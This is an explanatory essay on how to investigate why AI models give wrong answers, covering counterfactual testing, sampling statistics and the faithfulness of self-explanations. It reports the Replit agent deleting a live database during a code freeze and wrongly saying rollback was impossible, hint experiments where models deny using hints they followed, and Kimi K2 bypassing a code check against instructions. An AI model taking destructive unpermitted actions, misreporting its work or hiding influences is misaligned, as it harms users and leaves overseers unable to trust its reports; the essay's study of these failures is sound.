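# Explaining why an AI model gave a wrong answer: finding the cause and judging the reasons it gives

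## Two questions about a wrong answer

A large language model is a program that produces text, some of which is wrong. When the model also controls other software, the error can be an action, such as deleting a file or paying the wrong account. To explain an error, people can look for what caused the output or ask the model for its reasons, and the two answers often differ. A model will nearly always give a reason when asked, usually one that sounds sensible, and people tend to assume it is the cause.

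In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing an AI agent from Replit. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that some of what it writes runs as commands. Replit's agent builds apps from instructions in plain English. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. Lemkin asked the agent what had happened, and the German technology site heise, in *Artificial intelligence*, quotes the reply from his screenshots. The agent said it had run a database command without permission "because I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". It later wrote that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible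 and that no automatic backups existed. This was wrong, since a backup did exist and Lemkin got the data back.

The sentence about panic is a self-explanation, which is a model's own statement, true or not, of why it gave an output. Part of it could be checked by looking in a log to see whether a query came back empty. But the agent offered no evidence that it "panicked", which is a claim about an inner state. Other parts of the confession read more like a conventional apology than a report. For example, the agent wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", but by SaaStr's own account the project was nine days old.

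The sentence about panic leaves out other possible causes. At the time, Replit used a single database for both testing and live data, so a command issued during development could reach real records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Without them, the agent might have made its false statement about rollbacks by mistake, though Lemkin saw it as lying. The news site The Stack pointed out that Replit's public quick-start guide did describe a rollback that covers database changes. It also noted that Lemkin never posted the exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Without those, an outsider cannot rerun the case, and it is still not known why the agent issued the command.

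### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text so far is called the context. The model's weights, billions of numbers set during training, turn the context into a probability for each token that could come next. Software then picks one token, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. For an agent like Replit's, the context holds the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, the results of earlier commands and whatever the agent has already written.

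The random draw can change the rest of the answer. Suppose that after the words "A rollback is" a model gives "possible" a probability of 0.6 and "not" a probability of 0.3. In about three runs out of ten, the software picks "not". That word becomes part of the context, and the model continues with text that fits it, such as an apology and perhaps a technical reason why the data cannot be recovered. This can happen even if nothing in the model had determined beforehand that the data was gone.

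The cause of an error can lie in the prompt, in the sampling, in the weights and the training that shaped them, or in the surrounding software. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has collected examples. A model for reading chest X-rays learned from its training data to predict disease from hospital watermarks. In April 2026 two late stages of training together gave GPT models a fixation on goblins. The chatbot Grok kept turning conversations to "white genocide" in South Africa after somebody sabotaged its system prompt. Causes can also combine, as when training makes a model prone to an error that appears only under a certain prompt, and only in some runs.

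### What counts as a cause

With this many possible causes, an investigator needs a test. The usual one is counterfactual dependence, under which a feature caused the output if the output would not have occurred without that feature and with everything else the same. For people this is mostly a thought experiment, but an investigator can rerun a language model from the same context if someone saved that context.

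The investigator makes a counterfactual edit, a change to one feature of the input with the rest held fixed, and looks at whether the output changes. Since sampling is random, one run before the edit and one after it prove little. What the investigator compares is the behaviour rate, the share of repeated samples from one prompt that show the behaviour in question:

effect of the edit = P(behaviour | original input) − P(behaviour | edited input)

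Suppose, with invented numbers, that Replit's agent issues the destructive command in 30 of 100 reruns from the original context, and in 5 of 100 when the investigator replaces the empty query result with a normal one. The effect is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. This describes the prompt's effect across reruns, but it does not fully settle whether the empty result caused the actual deletion. If the empty result never prevented a deletion, about 5 of the 30 deletions would have happened anyway, so the chance that any particular deletion depended on it is about 25 in 30. When outputs are sampled randomly, a probability like this is often the best available answer about a single output.

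It also matters which behaviour goes into the formula. If Replit had kept separate test and live databases, the same command would have wiped a test copy, so the shared database was a cause of the loss of live data. But it may not have affected the probability that the agent would issue the command. People who argue about what "caused the incident" are sometimes explaining different things, such as the command and the loss of data.

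The formula fails when two causes are each sufficient. Take a shop whose chatbot tells a customer that returns are open for 60 days, when the true limit is 30. Its context contains an outdated policy page and an outdated list of common questions, and both give 60 days. The invented behaviour rates are these:

| What the context contains | Share of answers giving 60 days |
|---|---|
| Both outdated pages | 0.96 |
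| Only the list of questions | 0.96 |
| Only the policy page | 0.96 |
| Neither | 0.02 |

Removing either page alone has an effect of zero, but removing both has an effect of 0.94. An investigator who tested the pages one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, though together they account for nearly all the wrong answers. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The remedy is to edit possible causes in combination, but this can take many tests, since ten possible causes make 1,023 combinations. In practice, a clear effect from a single edit is good evidence that the feature mattered, while a null effect is much weaker evidence that it didn't.

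Effects measured one at a time can also add up to more than the whole, so they are not shares of the blame. If the chatbot gave the wrong answer only when both pages were present, removing either one would have the full effect of 0.94.

### Planting a cause

An experimenter can also add a cause to the input on purpose and see whether the model's explanation mentions it. This is called the hint test, and it is one of the simplest uses of counterfactual dependence. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say B, then asks the same question with an added line, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model answers C much more often over repeated samples with the remark than without it, the hint made a difference. An explanation that argues for C from the subject matter and never mentions the professor has then left out something the experimenter knows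 affected the answer.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reviews experiments of this design, including cases in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while their answers followed the hint. The design is attractive because the experimenters know part of the correct explanation in advance, which is almost never true of an error in ordinary use. It can show that an explanation omits the one planted influence, but not whether the reasons the explanation does give helped produce the answer.

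### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the output, and merely plausible if it only sounds right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept confusing the two. They gave the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case if the judge believes it reflects how the model reached its prediction.

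Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot rate faithfulness by reading an explanation, because if they already understood the model they would not need one. Such ratings measure plausibility. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

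They also warn against scoring explanations by how closely they match the ones people would give. Of their warnings, this one matters most for errors, because human-written explanations reflect what a model should have done, and in an error it did something else. The explanation readers find most natural will probably treat the mistake as a reasonable slip, such as panic at seeing an empty database.

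Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for a given model, task or even a single input, rather than requiring it to be perfectly faithful. An explanation approximates the process behind an output, so it loses information, and a determined critic can always find an input on which it misleads. This bears on the hint test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends the view that the reasoning a model writes before its answer can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is at least possible, because a hint might steer a model towards considerations in favour of C, and those considerations might then help produce the answer. The explanation would be incomplete rather than false, but it would still leave out what a person needed to find out why the answer was wrong.

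### Having a reason and acting on it

The philosopher Donald Davidson drew this distinction in his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. A woman who visits her rich aunt may be fond of her and may also hope to inherit. Both reasons make sense of the visit, but if only the hope of inheriting caused it, her fondness doesn't explain it. Davidson held that the "because" in "she went because she was fond of her aunt" is causal, so showing that a reason fits an action is never enough to show that it was the reason. Similarly, an empty database fits the agent's command, but finding out whether it produced the command takes reruns and edits.

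Psychologists have shown that people easily get this wrong about themselves. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described asking 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

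Another of their experiments comes close to a hint test. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, among them "ocean-moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the relevant pair doubled the frequency of the target word (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason, instead writing things like "My mother uses Tide". As in Davidson's case, such a reason was probably often true, and it was a good one, but for about half of those who gave the target word it was not what made the difference. When the experimenters asked directly whether the word pairs had had an effect, about a third of the students agreed. Nisbett and Wilson compared the number who agreed with the number whom the cue had probably influenced, which they estimated by subtracting the rate without the cue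 from the rate with it. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for one the reports came to 244% of the estimate.

They concluded that people asked about the causes of their behaviour mostly consult a theory of what usually causes what, rather than looking inward, and report whatever seems a likely cause. On this view, a report can be correct without any introspection when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible. An older experiment by Norman Maier supports the idea. His subjects had to tie together two cords hanging too far apart to reach at once, and most were stuck until Maier casually set one cord swinging. Slightly less than a third later credited this cue. Some subjects had first seen a useless cue, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited the weight and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

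The evidence has limits. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people turned out no better than their subjects'. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the article's legacy "mixed" because it was widely cited but no research programme continued its work. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study does not show introspection to be untrustworthy, because it asked people about the psychological causes of their decision, and the proper object of introspection is the process of deciding. That may be right, but it matters little for explaining errors, because the investigator is looking for the cause, which the shoppers got wrong.

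### Explanations as further output

Language models need not misreport themselves in the way people do, but there is a more direct argument for doubting their explanations. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) considers a model that has produced an output O and is then asked for an explanation E. Sarkar calls such explanations "outputs like any other". The model writes E token by token, as it wrote O, producing whatever its training has made a likely response to such a request. It does not look up which weights or training examples were at work in producing O, and if that information is unavailable while the model writes E, then E cannot reflect it. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt changes the wording of both but gives the explanation no better grounding.

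Sarkar's example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT answered that the case was real and could be found in legal databases. Lemkin was in much the same position when the agent wrote that the data was beyond recovery, because he too had tested one output by asking for another.

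How much the argument proves depends on its "if". It shows that nothing in the way a model generates text guarantees a faithful self-explanation, and that a confident tone doesn't provide that guarantee either. A self-explanation can still be right in the way Nisbett and Wilson describe, when the likely-sounding cause is also the real one. The premise about access is also open to doubt. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, the computation at each new token can draw on internal states from earlier positions in the text, including those from which the model wrote its answer. Some information about how O came about may therefore be available while the model writes E. Researchers have measured the accuracy of self-explanations to find out whether models use it.

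Researchers call an explanation a post-hoc rationalisation when it justifies an output after the fact without reporting what caused it. Sarkar thinks even this term credits the model with too much reflection. Such an explanation can still help a user judge whether a spreadsheet formula is correct, because the user can check the model's account of what the formula does against the formula itself. The user has no similar way to check a statement that an agent panicked.

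### Which inputs, and which internal steps

Investigators who set aside the model's own account can look for causes at two levels. A behavioural explanation identifies which features of the input affect the output. Investigators can find one just by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, and it is often enough to fix the problem. Once the shop knows that two outdated pages lead its chatbot to give 60 days, it can delete them, and it can expect trouble with any other question those pages answer. The shop still does not know how the model gets from the pages to the answer.

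A mechanistic explanation identifies the internal steps that produce the output. An attribution graph, for instance, shows which internal features contributed to which others on one prompt. Such an explanation can distinguish processes that look the same from outside. Suppose one program multiplies by looking up products in a table, and another carries out the multiplication. Both give the same answer for every pair of numbers in the table, so testing those pairs cannot tell them apart. Someone who has seen the steps knows which program will fail on a pair outside the table, and where to intervene to change that. This kind of explanation requires access to the model's weights. With the saved context and enough reruns, Lemkin or Replit could have looked for a behavioural explanation of the deleted database. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude models, whose weights are not public, so a mechanistic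 explanation would have had to come from Anthropic.

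## Recording and reproducing the error

Rerunning a model requires a saved copy of its context, and the record of an error rarely lasts long. Users delete chats, companies replace the models they host, and an agent that keeps working may overwrite the files it misread. The investigation therefore starts with collecting everything that was in the model's context when it made the error.

### What to save

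The record should let someone send the model the same input again under the same conditions.

| What to save | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Full message history | Every earlier turn is part of the input, including an odd remark from an hour before |
| System prompt | Users rarely see it, and the company can change it at any time |
| Exact model version | One product name can cover several sets of weights |
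| Sampling settings | Temperature, for example, controls how often the software picks a less probable token |
| Retrieved documents | The same search may return a corrected page tomorrow |
| Tool results | They show what the agent had to go on, such as whether a query came back empty |
| File state | The same command does different things to different files |

*If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, an essay on investigating harmful actions by AI agents, gives the transcript and snapshots of the file system as the bare minimum to record. Many companies keep less than the table lists. Jankov and Piernot (2026) write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that business software often logs an AI service's inputs and outputs but omits the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents and the configuration.

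It is best to save the input as the model received it, because this can differ from the conversation on the screen. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic describes a bug in its coding agent, Claude Code. A change on 26 March 2026 was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had done things. Anyone who reran the complete conversation would have given the model reasoning that it lacked at the time, and might not have reproduced the error.

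Live outside services are the hardest part to replay, because web pages and bank balances change, and rerunning a payment would send the money again. Saved tool results avoid this problem up to the moment of the error. After that, a rerun may issue a command that the original run never issued, so there is no saved result for it. The essay suggests having a language model make up a realistic one. This lets the rerun continue, but the invented result may differ from the real one in a detail that matters, so a finding that depends on it deserves less confidence.

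### From a complaint to a rate

To make the error countable, the investigator turns the complaint into a yes-or-no question that two people reading the same output would answer the same way. For the shop in the previous section, whose true limit is 30 days, "The chatbot gets our returns policy wrong" could become "Does the answer give a return period other than 30 days?" The investigator then fixes the wording before looking at any new samples. Otherwise it is too easy to widen the question until the error rate looks alarming, or to narrow it until the problem seems to disappear.

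Next come the reruns. If the answer is yes in k of n samples from the saved context, the estimated behaviour rate p is k/n. Its standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically lands from the true rate, is:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 30 yeses in 100 samples, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 0.046. The true rate is probably within two standard errors of the measured rate, or between about 21% and 39%. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many samples. When an investigator compares the rates before and after an edit, both have this sampling uncertainty.

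The formula fails when the behaviour never appears, because it then gives a standard error of zero. If an error occurs 10% of the time, the chance that 30 samples all miss it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. When n samples show no errors, the upper limit on the true rate (at 95% confidence) is about 3/n, so 30 clean samples cannot rule out a rate of nearly 10%. An investigator needs about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of an error that occurs 1% of the time.

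Rates in this range occur in practice. In one test described in the essay, the model Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed a check on its code, against its instructions, in 13% of runs. Someone who reran that task ten times would have had about a one in four chance of never seeing this happen.

With an agent, the investigator must also choose where to restart. Rerunning from the first message measures how often the whole task goes wrong, while rerunning from just before the bad command measures how often it goes wrong given everything the agent had already done and written. The second rate can be much higher. The essay suggests using this difference to find the turn that drove the behaviour, by restarting from different turns somewhat like a binary search. This can save a lot of reading on a long transcript.

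### Why this rather than that

The yes/no question also determines what the error is compared with, and the cause can change with the comparison. For example, the shop's chatbot said 60 days rather than 30 because of the outdated pages in its context. It may have answered rather than passing the customer to a member of staff because a line in the system prompt told it to handle policy questions itself. If the previous customer asked the same thing with the same pages in the context and got 30, the pages can't explain why the two answers differed. That difference comes from the wording, the random draw or the servers.

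These answers are compatible, but people who don't state the contrast can argue for a long time about which answer is the "real" cause. Writing the contrast down beside the yes/no question helps prevent this.

### Systematic and random errors

If 96 of 100 reruns give 60 days, the error is systematic, and something in the context or the weights makes that answer likely. If only two do, the error is due much more to chance.

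Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how the errors of several reasoning models divide between these two kinds. They used a standard decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its mistakes have no consistent direction.

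When runs are scored only as pass or fail, the behaviour rate determines how the error splits into bias and variance. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, a model that fails a share p of the time has an average score of 1 − p. Its squared bias is p² and its variance is p(1 − p), which add up to p. Error-incoherence, the variance's share of that total, is therefore 1 − p. It is 0.05 for a failure that occurs in 95% of runs and 0.9 for one that occurs in 10%. When several wrong answers are possible, the investigator also needs to record which one appeared. If a model is wrong in 90 of 100 runs and picks C every time it is wrong, it has a systematic error. If it spreads those 90 answers evenly over B, C and D, much of its error is scatter.

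Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. In all of them, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning partly reflects harder questions, so the researchers also split each question's samples at the median length. The longer half was still clearly more incoherent, with about the same accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

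I would expect the finding about length to matter most for agents, whose runs are long.

The research dates from summer 2025. Its method requires questions with a known right answer, so the results are little evidence about open-ended work. For the science and general-knowledge questions, the researchers also varied the worked examples in the prompt from sample to sample, so some of what they count as variance comes from changes in the input. An investigator who holds the context fixed should see less variance.

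Now suppose the chatbot said 60 days once, and 200 reruns from the saved context all give 30. The true error rate is probably below 1.5%, so no edit to the prompt could lower it by more than that. The random choice of a token may explain why this run went wrong and the others did not, but a model will still give a reason if asked. The prompt could have raised the error rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100, but showing this would take many hundreds of reruns, which is likely to be worthwhile only for a company with a great many customers.

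Random errors also need a different remedy. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging can't help when a model deletes a database, because a single deletion does the damage. Requiring confirmation before the command runs helps more in that case.

### Faults outside the model

An error may also fail to recur when the prompt is rerun because something in the system around the model was broken at the time and has since been fixed. xAI, Elon Musk's company, attributed two incidents with Grok, the chatbot it runs on the social network X, to causes of this kind.

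The first was the "white genocide" episode of May 2025. According to the xAI statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), somebody made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI also said the change had bypassed its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). When CNBC asked, Grok replied that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas, according to eWeek. If xAI had already reversed the change by then, Grok's context would have contained no record of it.

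In July 2025 Grok began praising Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that late on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see what changed, and identified three passages as responsible. In them, Grok was told not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said these instructions led Grok to echo the extremist posts in a thread instead of declining to respond. Ablations are the right kind of evidence, but the quoted statement doesn't include how often the behaviour occurred with or without these passages, so outsiders can't check the result.

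Musk gave a different explanation on 12 July, in a post that appears in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025). He wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both accounts can be true, because they answer different questions. The update may explain why Grok praised Hitler on 8 July and not on 6 July. Explaining why a model with those instructions praised Hitler, rather than merely being rude, requires looking at its training.

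A month later X briefly suspended Grok's account, and users asked the chatbot why. At first it called the reports false and said that a screenshot of the suspension dated from July, according to NDTV (2025). AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) collected its later explanations, which included its statements about genocide in Gaza, a technical bug, X's rules on hateful conduct, and wrong answers that users had reported. Grok also told an AFP reporter that an update in July had loosened its filters. This resembles xAI's published explanation of the Hitler episode and may come from it. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok did not know the reason. X gave no official explanation against which to check Grok's answers. Because the platform carries out suspensions, the model has no information about the reason for one unless it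 appears in the model's context.

The Grok faults left a trace in the instructions, but faults in the software that runs a model can be much harder to see. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three such bugs. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 when it began on 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic across its servers. The second gave high probabilities to tokens that rarely fit the context, so Thai characters could appear in an English answer. The third sometimes excluded the most probable token, so the software could pick the wrong word even when the model had computed sensible probabilities.

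From outside, all this looked like random error. Anthropic says that with the third bug, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on things like whether debugging tools were on. The first bug also undermines the formula for the standard error, which assumes independent samples. If a user's request went to the wrong server, their follow-up messages probably went there too, so ten bad answers in one session might be only one piece of evidence. It helps to spread reruns over different days, sessions and, where possible, providers. The second bug, for instance, never reached the versions of Claude that Amazon and Google host.

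The April 2026 report on Claude Code describes a similar case. Besides the bug that cleared old reasoning, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning in March and added a line to the system prompt in April limiting the length of answers. Each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments inside the company made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took over a week to find its cause. The length limit had passed weeks of testing. Anthropic discovered its effect only by removing lines of the prompt one by one and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

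Sometimes the cause is in the model itself. Starting with GPT-5.1, for example, GPT models mentioned goblins more and more often, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced this habit to incentives in training. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reported that OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered its training data. The company had already begun training GPT-5.5 by then, so it also had to add an instruction against goblins to that model's prompt.

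### Who holds the records

In nearly all of these cases, the decisive evidence was inside the company. Members of the US Congress, for example, had to ask xAI what had gone wrong with Grok. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), they asked whether the company had followed its usual process for the May and July updates, and whether testing beforehand had given any warning.

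Even the company may not have all the records it needs. Anthropic's privacy controls limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, and in 2025 this kept them from examining the interactions they needed to reproduce the bugs. A user who wants an error investigated should therefore report the conversation itself. When one business builds on another's model, the records are also scattered. Jankov and Piernot point out that the organisation legally required to explain a decision often lacks the evidence, and that its software supplier, the cloud provider or the model's developer may hold parts of it.

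An ordinary user can usually save the visible conversation, the time and the name of the model. They can then compare the time with public notices of faults. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), for example, is a dated log of the September incident that links to the full postmortem. When OpenAI opened *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) on 27 October, it said it was investigating a potential issue but gave no cause. System prompts are sometimes public too, and xAI said after the July incident that it would publish Grok's.

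People in the EU have some limited legal rights to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, and the decision significantly affects a person. That person can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover the logs, and a chatbot's mistake about a returns policy would not normally qualify. The right was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Because the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, it is unclear how much anyone can get from it before those dates.

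The EU's older data protection law, the GDPR, gives people subject to fully automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. It held that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a copy of the algorithm would not be enough. It also suggested that it might be enough to tell them how far the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, which amounts to reporting a counterfactual edit.

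## Asking the model to explain itself

When a user asks "Why did you say that?", the chat software adds the question to the end of the conversation, and the model continues the text with an explanation. Some of the earlier computation is still available at that point, so the model has more to draw on than a stranger who has just read the transcript. Even so, experiments suggest that its explanation is often little better than the stranger's would be.

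### What remains of the earlier computation

A transformer processes each token in a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer produces an activation, a list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at that layer and position in the text. A step called attention lets later positions draw on activations at earlier ones. When the shop's chatbot explains why it said 60 days, it can draw on activations from the position just before "60", where it was computing which number to write. Clearing the activations from memory between messages changes little, because running the same weights on the same text reproduces them, apart from small rounding differences. The activations are lost if the company moves the conversation to a different model, or if the software drops part of the text, as the Claude Code bug did with the agent's older reasoning.

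This access is incomplete. Attention at any layer draws only on what the layers below it computed, so the model cannot access the final layer's output from the step that produced "60", and it can access the results of other late layers only late in the processing of each new token. The random draw also happens outside the model. If "60" had a probability of 0.2 and "30" a probability of 0.8, the activations may contain traces of both options, but they don't record why the software picked "60".

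A model may also fail to use information it has access to. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues point out in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) that standard training never rewards a model for correctly predicting how it would behave in a separate conversation. Much the same applies to explanations of past answers, because the people and programs that grade a model's output can judge whether an explanation sounds right but can rarely check it against the true cause. Training therefore favours explanations that fit the transcript, whether or not they also draw on the activations that produced the answer.

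Explanations can also change between runs, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating any single run as definitive. If five copies of one conversation produce five incompatible reasons for the same answer, at least four of the reasons are wrong.

### Crediting a suggestion that mattered

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often eleven frontier models correctly report that a user's remark affected their answer. The researchers asked the models 1,708 questions, about half trivia and half built around common misconceptions. They asked each one with a remark like "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure", once with a correct X and once with a wrong one. The prompt told the model to end with a line beginning "RELIED ON:" that named any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none".

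To find out whether the remark had mattered, the researchers removed it and asked the question four more times. They then labelled the remark as follows:

- influential, if the model gave the suggested answer when the remark was there, and at most one of the four reruns gave that answer without it
- non-influential, if the model gave some other answer, or if at least three reruns gave the suggested answer anyway
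- unscored, if the model gave the suggested answer and exactly two reruns did too

The model's last line is accurate if it credits an influential remark or leaves out a non-influential one. Since influential remarks were rare, a model that always wrote "none" would be right most of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives the two kinds of case equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential remarks credited + share of non-influential remarks left out)

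Always crediting the remark, never crediting it and guessing at random all score 0.50.

| Model | Credited when influential | Credited when non-influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 5% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 nano | 20% | 9% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 16% | 3% | 0.56 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
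| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 3% | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models credited an influential remark in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 did so more often, but they also credited many remarks that had made no difference. GPT-5 mini's two rates are so close that a user can learn almost nothing from its statement. A wrong suggestion was influential for at most 5.9% of the trivia questions and 11.8% of the misconceptions, so each row is based on 126 to 396 influential cases.

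How accurately a model reports what influenced its answer also depends on where the information appears. In a smaller test of eight of the models, the researchers put an answer key in the system prompt, marked as being for grading only. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited the key in 92% of the 40 cases where the key influenced its answer, and never otherwise, although it had credited only 8% of users' influential remarks. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini never credited the key, though it influenced only 8 and 14 of their answers, respectively. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had already found that faithfulness varied a great deal with the model and the dataset. It seems unsafe to assume that a model that acknowledges one kind of influence will acknowledge another.

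The labels are imperfect because each is based on only four reruns. If a model would give the suggested answer half the time without the remark, the remark has a 31% chance of being labelled influential and the same chance of being labelled non-influential. Human annotators checked 100 labels and questioned 8. A removal test also works poorly when several causes are each enough to produce the answer. Either of the shop's two outdated pages was enough to produce the wrong answer, so removing one would rarely change it. The test would nearly always label both pages non-influential, and a chatbot that wrote "RELIED ON: none" would count as accurate.

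### Explanations that help an observer predict

Like the hint test, Zhou and colleagues' method checks only whether a model's explanation mentions one planted influence. In 2023 Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed a broader test for language models, called counterfactual simulatability. It measures how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output on altered inputs. If the explanation gives a patient's age as the reason for predicting heart disease, the observer should be better at guessing what the model would predict for a younger patient with the same test results.

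The results depend heavily on how the researchers alter the inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, repeat an example from the 2023 paper. A model explains that a hummingbird (2 grams) is heavier than a pea (1 gram), and the observer has to predict whether the model will say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That depends on the weight the model gives a dollar bill, which isn't in the explanation.

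Mayne, Kang and colleagues avoided such questions by taking the altered cases from real data. Seven datasets supplied descriptions of, for example, patients, employees and bank customers, and each altered case differed from the original in at most two features. Eighteen models, from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, made yes-or-no predictions about these people and explained them. Five other models then guessed each model's answer to the altered case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

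normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The actual normalised gains were between 11% and 37%, which corresponds to 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Explanations from all 18 models improved the observers' accuracy on average. This is evidence in favour of self-explanations, and an investigator who ignored them would lose useful information.

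The average includes some bad cases. For 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five observers guessed wrong even after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Explanations of these moral dilemmas were the least useful, with a normalised gain of 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes predictions. In the income task, however, changing sex or race did not make observers more likely to be misled, although changing education did. This suggests that most of the misleading explanations arose because the models had difficulty describing how the features combined, not because they were hiding a bias.

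Much of the gain may also come from an account of why any model might give a particular answer, rather than from the model explaining itself. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, observers did nearly as well. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and the difference was smaller for the other families.

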